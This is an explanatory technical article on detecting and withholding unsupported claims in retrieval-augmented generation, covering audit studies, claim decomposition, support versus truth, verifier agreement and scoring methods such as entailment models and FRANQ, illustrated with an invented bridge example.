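# Withholding unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented generation: verification, confidence thresholds and error control

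## How retrieved documents become an answer, and where unsupported claims enter

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. A language model on its own writes from its parameters, the numbers set during training. These hold many facts, but nobody can look up or correct those facts one at a time. RAG gives the model a searchable collection of documents to draw on as well. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a pre-trained text generator to an index of Wikipedia and found that the combination wrote more specific and more factual text than a generator working from its parameters alone. Chatbots that search the web now work this way, as do Google's AI Overviews and the assistants that companies run over their own files.

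Readers can check an answer against the retrieved documents, but the model can still make claims that the documents do not support. These claims read as fluently as the rest of the answer and often have a citation beside them. Before showing the answer, the system can remove the statements that fail a check or withhold the whole answer. Both options rely on a check that makes mistakes, so someone has to decide how much error to accept.

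### From question to answer

Before a RAG system takes any questions, its builders split its documents into passages, or chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, and the retriever returns the chunks whose lists are most similar to the question's. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built to resemble those in industry, which adds a reranker, a second model that reads each retrieved chunk together with the question and reorders the chunks. Only the top few reach the generator, the language model that writes the answer.

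Chatbots that search the live web also write their own search queries. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it issued about three queries per prompt on average and received about 43 web addresses; Claude issued fewer than two and received about 17. ChatGPT cited only 13% of the addresses it received, so the model usually has far more text available than the reader sees.

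In an invented example, someone asks a RAG system about the history of the old bridge in a town called Tarnwick. The retriever returns three passages. According to a local history page, the bridge opened in 1887 and the town's ferry, no longer needed, stopped running that autumn. A walking guide describes five stone arches. A council notice mentions that a flood in 1952 damaged two of them. The generator writes five sentences from these passages.

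What happens next, in a system that checks its answers, follows a sequence that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, lay out. A parser splits the answer into claims, single statements that a reader could check one by one. A verifier, which may be a model or a simple rule, takes each claim and the retrieved text and returns a score for support. A claim counts as supported if the retrieved text, read normally, establishes it. The system drops claims that score too low, and a merger writes the survivors into a paragraph. The Tarnwick answer comes out of the verifier like this (the scores are as invented as the town):

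| Claim | Score | Supported? | What the passages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge opened in 1887. | 0.96 | Yes | The history page gives the year. |
| 2. The bridge has five stone arches. | 0.91 | Yes | The walking guide describes them. |
| 3. The engineer Edmund Varley designed the bridge. | 0.84 | No | No passage names an engineer. |
| 4. The bridge replaced a ferry. | 0.70 | Yes | The history page establishes it, in other words. |
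| 5. A flood destroyed the bridge in 1952. | 0.35 | No | The council notice reports damage to two arches. |

### Where the unsupported claims come from

Sometimes the passage that answers the question never reaches the generator. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The best passage in their collection explained that the country faces the part of the Pacific where 60% of typhoons form, but it said "the country" instead of naming it, and the retriever scored it as irrelevant. Such a gap does no harm if the model responds that it lacks the information to answer. In another of their cases, the question was which of two defendants received the longer prison term. The reranker had discarded the passage that gave one defendant's term, which was eight years. The model wrote that this term was not in its context, but still answered that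 the other defendant's four-year term was longer.

In other cases the system retrieves the right passage, but the answer misstates it. The claim about the Tarnwick flood, for example, turns damage to two arches into the destruction of the bridge. Leung and colleagues found the same kind of error with figures. Asked which of two companies had cut its liabilities more, the model added two numbers from the text and reported a reduction of $50 million, when the correct figure was $30 million.

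The generator can also add material that came from none of the retrieved passages. One answer in the same study attributed a history of Parkinson's disease to a hospital patient whose retrieved records never mention it. The name Edmund Varley is another such addition, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model recalled it from training or made it up. The name may still be correct, for example if a parish register in the collection mentions Varley and the retriever missed it. The claim would then be factual (it agrees with the world) but not faithful (it does not agree with the retrieved text), and a verifier that is given only the three passages should still mark it as unsupported.

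How common each route is depends heavily on the questions. Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine through their pipeline and had a language model sort the 832 wrong answers by cause. The model attributed 229 to missed retrieval and 207 to chunks that broke off in the wrong place, which also tends to cause missed retrieval. It attributed 178 to misinterpretation, 34 to fabricated content and only 4 to reliance on the model's own knowledge. The sorting is rough, since it matched human annotators on the responsible stage in 57.8% of cases and on the exact type of error in 40.3%. Some of the wrong answers had only left something out. The count for the model's own knowledge is low largely because the dataset's questions are so specific to its own documents that a model is unlikely to remember anything relevant.

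Results differ for questions about public facts. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products, each loaded with the same 1,000 documents, on 1,000 short factual questions. The documents contained no answer to 18 of the questions, and each of those was asked three times. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, although it had been instructed to decline in such cases. OpenAI's answered in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. Many of these answers were correct, including 33 of Google's 53, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have flagged them as unsupported. The ranking deserves little weight because all three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, they ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and 18 questions make a small sample. The finding that all three products sometimes answered from memory is harder to dismiss.

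Unsupported claims can also enter when a system divides a research task among several agents, because text and citations pass from one model to the next, often in compressed form. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces mistakes through three such open-source systems. Most agents made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, which coordinates the others. Most of these were citation errors, but 31% of that agent's own errors were hallucinations.

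### How often deployed tools make unsupported statements

The largest recent count of unsupported claims covers Google's AI Overviews. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them returned an overview. A language model split the overviews into claims, compared 98,020 of those claims with the text of the pages each overview cited, and classified 11.0% as unsupported. For about 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the matter; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim; and for 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. About 42% of the overviews had no unsupported claims.

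Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, so its judgments look sound. The sources it was given are a larger concern. Xu and colleagues excluded social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also raise the rate, because forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers' crawler reached them.

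The same product did far worse in another test in September 2026. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) searched Google with 3,611 health questions from a benchmark of realistic medical conversations. A small classifier found support for only 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimate that 56.7% had support (confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

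That leaves roughly 43% of cited statements without support in one study and 11% of claims in the other. The subject of health does not explain the gap, since health had the lowest unsupported rate in Xu and colleagues' data, at about 5% (though from only 74 overviews). But the benchmark questions were much harder. They averaged 44 words, while most of the trending searches had three or fewer. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the harder questions and the different checkers contributed to the gap, but neither study can separate their effects. Rates like these depend on the kind of question and the checker as much as on the product.

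Both studies check claims only against the pages that the answer cites, although the model also had the other search results. Amani and colleagues checked those too. Across the chatbots they studied, the citation directly after a claim supported it 30 to 46% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. A filter that reads all the retrieved text would rightly keep these claims, even though they lack a proper citation. Upwards of 15 to 20% of claims had no support in anything retrieved, and these also scored lowest on factual accuracy. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation.

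Some audits report far higher rates. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that 97.5% of statements were unsupported in the deep-research mode of the search tool Perplexity. The study's automated judge agreed only moderately with human raters (correlation 0.62), so the judge's errors probably explain part of this extreme figure.

### Removing a claim, or declining the question

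Filtering removes individual claims from an answer and keeps the rest. Suppose the Tarnwick system keeps every claim that scores at or above a threshold. At 0.9, it keeps the claims about the opening date and the arches but drops the one about the ferry, which the history page supports. At 0.8, it still drops the ferry claim and also keeps the claim about the engineer, which has no support. No threshold sorts all five claims correctly, because the engineer claim scores higher than the ferry claim, so any threshold low enough to keep the ferry claim keeps both. The right threshold depends on how bad it is to keep an unsupported claim compared with dropping a supported one.

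Filtering can only remove claims, so it cannot supply the name of the bridge's designer or change "destroyed" back to "damaged". At a threshold of 0.97 it removes every claim, and the usual convention, which Chen and colleagues criticise, counts the resulting empty answer as free of error.

A system abstains when it gives no answer to a question, either because filtering has removed every claim or because the system declines the question as a whole. If the user had asked only who designed the bridge, the system should have abstained, because none of the three passages contained the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues tested three commercial products that were all between 97.0% and 98.0% accurate when they answered, but the share of questions they declined ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. Abstaining can also be a mistake. In pilot runs, a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product were refusals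 in cases where the retrieved text contained the answer.

The reject option, which lets a classifier withhold an answer, is much older than language models. Later literature credits it to C. K. Chow, who published *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* in 1957 and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* in 1970. For example, a machine that reads printed characters can pass a smudged letter to a person. The more letters it passes on, the fewer mistakes it should make on the rest.

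*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with a reject option as a predictor *h* joined to a rejector *r*. For an input *x*, the system outputs *h*(*x*) if the rejector accepts the prediction and ∅ otherwise. It may reject because the input falls in a region where the predictor is unreliable, for instance where classes overlap, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) notes that newer work often calls this selective classification or abstention. Selective prediction is the broader term, which also covers tasks whose output is not a class label. In RAG, abstention applies the reject option once to a whole question, while filtering applies it to each claim separately, using the verifier's score in place of the classifier's confidence.

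*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts that Chow derived his trade-off by assuming complete knowledge of the probabilities involved, which are usually unknown in real problems. It adds that later researchers showed Chow's rule does badly when the estimates of those probabilities are far off. A verifier's score is at best such an estimate. In the Tarnwick example, the verifier gave 0.84 to a claim naming an engineer whom no passage mentions.

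## What counts as a claim, and what counts as support

Before a verifier can score claims, someone has to decide where each claim begins and ends, and what a passage must contain to support it. Both decisions look easy in the Tarnwick answer, because each of its sentences makes a single short claim.

### Cutting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three AI systems write short biographies and found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, some pieces were supported and others were not, so any single verdict on the sentence would have been partly wrong. The researchers therefore evaluated each atomic fact separately, defined as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. OpenAI's InstructGPT split the text into atomic facts, human annotators corrected the splits, and a second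 group checked each fact against English Wikipedia. A response's FActScore is the fraction of its facts that are supported. ChatGPT averaged 58.3%, and Perplexity's system, which could search the web, averaged 71.5%.

A claim extracted from a sentence can lose context that a checker needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If a checker then found that Smith opposes regulation in health care, it would reject the claim, although this evidence does not contradict the original sentence.

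The remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. It is hard to say how much context is enough, so Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence for each version separately and compare the verdicts. If the verdict changes, the shorter version lacked essential context. By this standard, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped secure Bush's presidency can stay as it is, because only one court fits.

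Their own extraction method, Claimify, processes an answer sentence by sentence. A language model first removes anything that can't be verified, then looks for ambiguous wording. If the question and the surrounding text don't make the meaning clear, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and adds inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Dropping ambiguous sentences suits a fact-checker, but a system that filters answers needs an extra rule for them because no verifier will score them.

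Good language models now seldom distort an answer when they extract claims from it. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with their source responses. One claim misstated its response, and 13 made sense only in context.

### How finer cutting changes the score

It is less clear how small the pieces should be. Metropolitansky and Larson observe that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York splits naturally into one claim per state, but could be split further until it yields "California exists". Some extractors do produce claims this trivial. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports one to the effect that 12 February 2025 is a date. Trivial claims nearly always pass, so they raise the share of claims counted as supported.

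Even sensible cuts change that share. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, show how existing tools divide the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One tool keeps it whole and another makes three claims of it. Suppose the retrieved page gives the same figure, with the same exclusion, but for 2025:

| Way of cutting | Claims | Supported |
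|---|---|---|
| Whole | The full sentence (fails, because the year is wrong) | 0 of 1 |
| In three | The population is 64.5 million (passes); the figure is for 2026 (fails); it excludes overseas departments (passes) | 2 of 3 |

The same thing happens with the Tarnwick answer. Three of its five claims are supported, or 60%. If an extractor split "A flood destroyed the bridge in 1952" into "There was a flood in 1952" and "The flood destroyed the bridge", the first part would pass and the share would rise to four of six, or 67%, though the answer had not changed. The split would also change what the reader sees. A filter would remove the original claim entirely, but after the split it would keep "There was a flood in 1952", with no connection to the bridge.

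*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on real text by using several methods to split the biographies collected by Min and colleagues into claims. The number of claims that agreed with the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography, depending on the method, and the FActScores for the same biographies also varied. The rate that Xu and colleagues reported for Google's AI Overviews also depends on how their model split the text.

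TriQua is meant to avoid the choice by storing a core statement together with its qualifiers, such as the time or place, and marking each part right or wrong. A wrong year then counts as one wrong part out of three, and the verifier still receives the whole statement. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human ones by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for the tool that keeps sentences whole. The gain is small, and the human scores were based on counts of atomic facts, which favours any method that counts small parts.

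*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into smaller pieces makes verdicts more accurate when each piece has its own matching evidence and reliable labels, but can make them less accurate when the evidence is coarse or the labels are noisy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests the precaution of checking each piece a second time with the full claim in view.

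### Support is not the same as truth

The usual test for support is entailment. A text entails a claim if a reader who accepts the text, and reads it normally, must also accept the claim. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the test for its model judge to whether it would be accurate to write "according to the citation" in front of the statement. A claim can fail because the text contradicts it, as with the claim about the Tarnwick flood, or because the text does not address it, as with the claim about Edmund Varley.

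Entailment does not test whether the text itself is true, so it measures faithfulness but not factuality. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, measures both with largely the same steps but different evidence. It compares claims with the passages that the system retrieved for the question to measure faithfulness, and runs a new search of a knowledge base for each claim to measure factuality.

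A claim can be supported but false, or true but unsupported. For the table below, suppose that the parish register names Varley correctly, that the bridge still stands, and that the ferry ran until 1889, contrary to the history page.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The bridge opened in 1887. | The ferry stopped running in 1887. |
| **Unsupported** | Edmund Varley designed the bridge. | A flood destroyed the bridge in 1952. |

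A perfect verifier would keep both claims in the top row and remove both in the bottom row. It would therefore show the reader one false claim and withhold one true claim.

### Hard cases

Some claims follow only from two passages together. "The 1952 flood damaged two of the bridge's five arches" combines the damage reported in the council notice with the number of arches given in the walking guide. This claim is supported because the retrieved text as a whole establishes it. A verifier that compares a claim with one passage at a time can miss that support. The method in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for instance, gathers documents in several rounds but scores each claim by its single best match.

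A claim can also be partly supported, like the flood claim, which is correct that there was a flood in 1952. Min and colleagues avoid a "partial" label because it is subjective and annotators may disagree on it. Thakur and colleagues use one and give it half credit. A filter has to either keep or remove a claim, and if it keeps a partly supported one, the reader also gets the unsupported part. Such a claim should therefore count as unsupported unless the extractor can split it.

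In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and classed 159 as ambiguous. About a tenth of the ambiguous examples involved numerical precision, such as a document that gives 1000.3 and a statement that gives 1000. A reader would normally accept the rounding if nothing depends on the decimal, but might not for a drug dose. Another fifth depended on background knowledge, such as whether a reader knows that the Red Devils are Manchester United. "Read normally" therefore leaves some room for judgement, because readers have different background knowledge.

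Retrieved passages sometimes contradict each other. If one page dated a bridge to 1887 and another to 1889, each date would have one page supporting it. FActScore assumes that such conflicts do not happen. Xu and colleagues counted claims on which passages conflict as unsupported, which is the safer rule for a filter, because the passages taken together establish neither date. A claim that reports both dates and their sources would be supported.

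An outdated passage can support a claim about the past but not the same claim about the present. For example, a 2015 notice naming the head of the council does not establish who holds the post now. If the notice has no date, the verifier cannot determine which period it describes and may pass a claim that has since become false. A claim can also lack a time frame. *R2VC* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system, treats this as a reason to give no definite verdict.

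A claim that something does not exist needs more support than passages that fail to mention it. Suppose the Tarnwick answer had added that no rule forbids swimming under the bridge, and none of the three passages mentions swimming. Supporting that claim would take a passage saying there is no such rule, or a document meant to be complete, such as a full list of the town's bylaws, that doesn't include one. People do sometimes infer absence from silence, however. When Perplexity's system credited the actress Julia Faye with the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, Min and colleagues classed this as a contradiction because her Wikipedia page and the film's didn't mention each other. The missing mentions are enough to make the claim unsupported, but they don't support the opposite claim, that Faye was not in the film. In the swimming case, the system could still make the narrower claim that the retrieved documents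 mention no such rule.

### Whether to withhold a true claim that the sources lack

Researchers disagree about the lower left cell of the table, where the claim is true but the retrieved text does not support it. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue that such a claim is not a hallucination. In their view, detecting false claims matters more than detecting unfaithful ones, and their method, FRANQ, estimates the chance that a claim is true even when the passages do not support it. The best argument for this view is that retrieval is fallible. If the parish register was in the collection and the retriever missed it, withholding Varley's name keeps a true claim from the reader because of the retriever's mistake. Unsupported claims are also often true. In the study by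 Do Rosario and colleagues, most of the answers that Google's product gave without support in its documents were correct.

One reason to withhold unsupported claims is that the system cannot identify which of them are true without other evidence, which is also difficult to judge. When Fadeeva and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to label claims for their dataset, its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time, so people had to review every claim with one of those two labels. Another reason is that unsupported claims are less likely to be true than supported ones, as Amani and colleagues found. Finally, a reader who asks for an answer from a set of documents usually wants to be able to check it there. Min and colleagues take a related view, defining support relative to a source that users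 consider trustworthy rather than to a single global truth.

Between these positions, *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes to weigh the retrieved text against the model's memory according to what the user seems to want. That is sensible, because the two sides mostly have different uses in mind. A user with a general question is worse off if a chatbot withholds a correct answer, but one who asks what a contract or a patient's record contains is misled by any addition, even a true one. For general questions, a system could also keep the claim and label it as coming from outside the documents, or run a second search for the claim itself. If that search found the parish register, the claim about Varley would become supported.

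### How often people and models agree

Even with a fixed definition, judges often reach different verdicts on the same claim. Thakur and colleagues studied answers to 36 questions from 45 submissions to TREC, a long-running series of search-technology evaluations backed by the US standards agency NIST. NIST-trained assessors read each sentence next to the first passage it cited and graded the support as full, partial or none. GPT-4o graded the same pairs.

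For 22 of the questions, with 6,742 pairs, the assessors graded from scratch, and their grade matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases. Given how often the assessors and GPT-4o used each grade, they would match about 34% of the time by chance. For the other 14 questions, with 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase probably came from assessors deferring to the grade they had seen.

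People working from scratch were stricter than GPT-4o, choosing "no support" for 35% of pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. The researchers then sampled 537 disagreements from the whole study and had another person judge them. For disagreements on the 22 questions assessed from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time. These figures cover only disputed pairs and rely on one extra judge, but they give reason not to assume the human grade is correct. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting line in the middle of a passage, or had apparently relied on their own memory of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, and in one case failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

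Many of these differences average out in comparisons of whole systems. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern a year later with the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B as judge. The model ranked systems much as people did, but its scores on individual topics were more scattered. A filter doesn't benefit from this averaging because it decides on one claim at a time.

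Agreement tends to be higher when the claim and the evidence are both short. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators graded 70 clinical claims, each paired with a verbatim quote. They agreed with each other on 91.4% of the pairs and with a model judge on 91.4% and 88.6%. Min and colleagues found that annotators checking atomic facts from generated biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system wrote the biography. Agreement was lower for claims from long research reports in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), where experts and a model judge agreed only 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim.

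The model was usually the more lenient judge in that study, as GPT-4o had been at TREC, but model judges are not always more lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it applied the ban on overstatement more strictly. A correction designed for one model judge may therefore shift another's verdicts in the wrong direction.

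Published benchmarks contain the same kind of mistake. From their 1,749 examples, Seo and colleagues picked out 344 in which a model had contradicted the official label and given plausible reasons. Two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of these. After a second round, the researchers concluded that 117 labels, or 6.7% of the whole collection, were wrong. When they corrected those labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small verification model, fell from second to fifth among nine. Wrong labels in a calibration set also shift the threshold that decides which claims a reader sees.

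## How a claim is scored against the retrieved text

Most verifiers score a claim by comparing it with the retrieved text, using embedding similarity, an entailment model, a general language model or a small model trained for the task. Other scores measure the generator's confidence in the claim, from its token probabilities or from how often it produces the same claim when sampled repeatedly.

### Embedding similarity

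The cheapest score reuses the retriever's method. If φ(*c*) and φ(*d*) are the lists of numbers for the claim *c* and a retrieved passage *d*, the score is the claim's similarity to its closest passage:

score(*c*) = max over *d* of cos(φ(*c*), φ(*d*))

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. Two texts on the same subject tend to score high even if one contradicts the other. An embedding model would probably score "A flood destroyed the bridge in 1952" as close to a notice that a flood in 1952 damaged two arches, because both describe flood damage to a bridge in the same year.

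Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how much damage this does. The study scored whole responses, using the average of an embedding score, an entailment score and a word-by-word comparison with the documents. For each dataset, Sinha set the threshold to flag about 95% of hallucinated responses, then counted how many faithful responses it flagged too. A false positive in this study is therefore a faithful response that the detector calls a hallucination, and a system that withholds whatever it flags would lose a good answer. (Chen and colleagues use the same term for an unsupported claim that survives the filter, which is the opposite mistake.)

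The embedding method had no false positives on Natural Questions, where Sinha made the hallucinations by swapping in answers to different questions. Its false positive rate was 50% on WikiBio (biographies written by GPT-3), 88% on RAGTruth (RAG answers from several models), and 100% on HaluEval (ChatGPT errors). On HaluEval, relaxing the target to catching 80% of hallucinations lowered the rate only to 90%, and replacing the average with OpenAI's largest embedding model left it at 100%. GPT-4o-mini, which Sinha mislabels as GPT-4, did much better when asked whether each HaluEval response was faithful. It flagged 7% of faithful responses, but caught only 67% of the hallucinations. At that catch rate, the embedding method would have flagged about 78% of faithful responses.

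HaluEval does not really belong on the real side of Sinha's contrast between synthetic and real hallucinations, because its creators instructed a model to hallucinate, as Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. The detector Chen and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval (F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right), but only 66 to 69% on errors that models had made without being told to. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports a similar gap for detectors that read a model's internal activity. Embedding similarity therefore misses HaluEval errors that a detector trained on examples spots easily.

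The RAGTruth result is more relevant to RAG because its errors arose naturally, but it is based on only 65 faithful responses (confidence interval 77% to 95%). The WikiBio figure is even weaker because about 92% of its 238 texts contained hallucinations, leaving only around 19 without them. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but similarity alone is clearly a poor test of support.

### Entailment models

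An entailment model takes a text and a claim and returns the probabilities that the text entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. The probability of entailment is used as the score. These models are small by current standards. The two that Chen and colleagues tested have 184 million and 356 million parameters.

Many entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences, so a builder has to decide how to apply them to longer passages. Document-level scoring gives the model all the retrieved text at once. Sentence-level scoring compares the claim with each sentence separately and combines the results. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. The conservative rule accepts a claim if at least one sentence supports it and none contradicts it. The other rule averages the scores of all sentences that support or contradict the claim.

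Sentence-level scoring fails when the support for a claim is spread across sentences. If the Tarnwick history page gives the bridge's opening in one sentence and the end of the ferry in the next, neither sentence alone shows that the bridge replaced a ferry. The conservative rule can also reject a good claim because of one stray sentence, such as one about another bridge with a different opening date. Document-level scoring avoids both problems, but the model may miss a small detail in a long text and can read only a limited amount at once.

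The evidence on entailment models is mixed. In Sinha's tests on HaluEval, an entailment score alone performed as badly as embeddings, and a combination of two entailment models still flagged 57% of faithful responses. Chen and colleagues found document-level entailment to be one of the best scores available. Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Sinha judged each response by its worst-scoring sentence, so one low score could get the whole response flagged, while Chen and colleagues scored short claims one at a time with a model trained on document-length texts.

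### Asking a language model for a number

A general language model can also act as the verifier. Given the question, the retrieved text and the claim, it outputs either a yes/no answer or a number between 0 and 1. This number expresses confidence and may have little to do with how often the model is right. The verifier typically fails by accepting a claim because it sounds plausible or matches information from the model's training, even though the retrieved text does not support it.

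Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of prompts for scoring claims. GPT-5 nano wrote answers from a supplied reference text, and open-weight models of various sizes scored the claims. The main tests used biographies, competition mathematics and search questions. To compare prompts on the biographies, the researchers set the threshold so that at least 90% of responses should contain no false claim, then measured, among other things, the share of true claims that were kept.

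Numeric scores consistently beat yes/no scores. With yes/no scores, a threshold keeps or removes all the claims marked "yes" together. Averaging the scores from five separate replies also helped in every case. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to point out the supporting evidence first, helped only some models. Giving the scorer the reference text generally let more true claims through, especially at strict targets.

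Larger scorers were not reliably better. Llama models improved with size, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes beat larger Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-120b did not consistently outperform gpt-oss-20b. On the biographies, the document-level entailment model matched or beat language models' stated confidence. On mathematics, however, stated confidence kept more of the true claims. The reference texts for the mathematics problems supplied background knowledge, so many correct steps probably were not entailed by any sentence in them.

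Chen and colleagues say the entailment model needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. But for a prompt and a reply of 1,000 tokens each, they estimate 4.9 × 10¹¹ operations for the entailment model and 1.44 × 10¹³ for gpt-oss-20b, which is only about 29 times as many. For Qwen3-8B, the ratio is about 67. Averaging five replies could raise both ratios above 100. Either way, the reduction in computation is large because the system has to score every claim in every answer.

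GPT-5 nano also supplied the labels in these tests. It agreed with two human annotators on about 77% of a sample of 200 claims, and the annotators agreed with each other on 73%. Small differences between scorers could therefore come from the labels. The comparison did not include a frontier model as a scorer, so it does not show that an entailment model can replace one.

### Repeated samples and token probabilities

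If a generator is sure of something, it should give the same answer when asked again. Methods based on this idea ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the wording, and score a claim by how well the answers agree. One of them, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If five answers all date a bridge to 1887, *H* is 0. If one of them says 1889, *H* rises to 0.50. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

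This approach misses mistakes that the generator makes every time. If the generator always misreads the council notice in the same way, every sample will include the false claim that the flood destroyed the bridge. The method also multiplies the computation needed to write an answer, and it is harder to use with long answers because the system has to find the same claim in several differently worded texts. Fadeeva and colleagues used sampling methods only for short answers.

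Token probabilities need no extra samples. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that express a claim gives

*p*(*c* | *x*, *r*) = ∏ *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *r*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

where *x* is the question, *r* the retrieved text and *y*ₜ each token in turn. The product shrinks as the claim gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, even if the longer claim is no more doubtful. Taking an average per token corrects for length, but an unusual choice of words still lowers the score when the claim itself is sound.

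Retrieval also makes models more confident in statements that appear in the retrieved text, whether or not those statements are correct, as Fadeeva and colleagues note. Token probabilities can be unavailable too. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) found in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* that OpenAI's interface for GPT-6 Astra does not return them.

### FRANQ: a different score for faithful and unfaithful claims

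FRANQ, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, combines several of these scores to estimate whether a claim is true. It starts from the observation that a claim can go wrong in two ways. If the claim came from the passages, the model may have picked the wrong fact from them. If it came from the model's memory, the memory may be wrong. FRANQ estimates each risk separately and weights the two estimates by how likely the claim is to be faithful:

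P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) × P(true | unfaithful)

For long answers, P(faithful) comes from AlignScore, a small model that measures whether a text supports a claim. The estimate for faithful claims is the token probability given above. For unfaithful claims, FRANQ removes the passages from the prompt and has the generator recompute the probability of the same tokens, which measures how likely the claim is from the model's memory alone. These numbers are on different scales, so the main version of FRANQ adjusts each one using labelled claims of the matching kind. About 300 labelled claims were enough for long answers.

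Suppose the claim about Edmund Varley has a token probability of 0.9 with the passages and 0.3 without them. If the verifier's 0.84 served as P(faithful), FRANQ would return 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.80. A better verifier might have put P(faithful) at 0.10, which would lower the result to 0.36, so errors in the faithfulness score carry over into FRANQ's result. If the model had learned enough about Varley in training to give the claim a probability of 0.9 even without the passages, the result would be 0.90 regardless of the verifier's score. A filter using FRANQ would then keep the claim even though none of the passages supports it, as FRANQ's designers intend.

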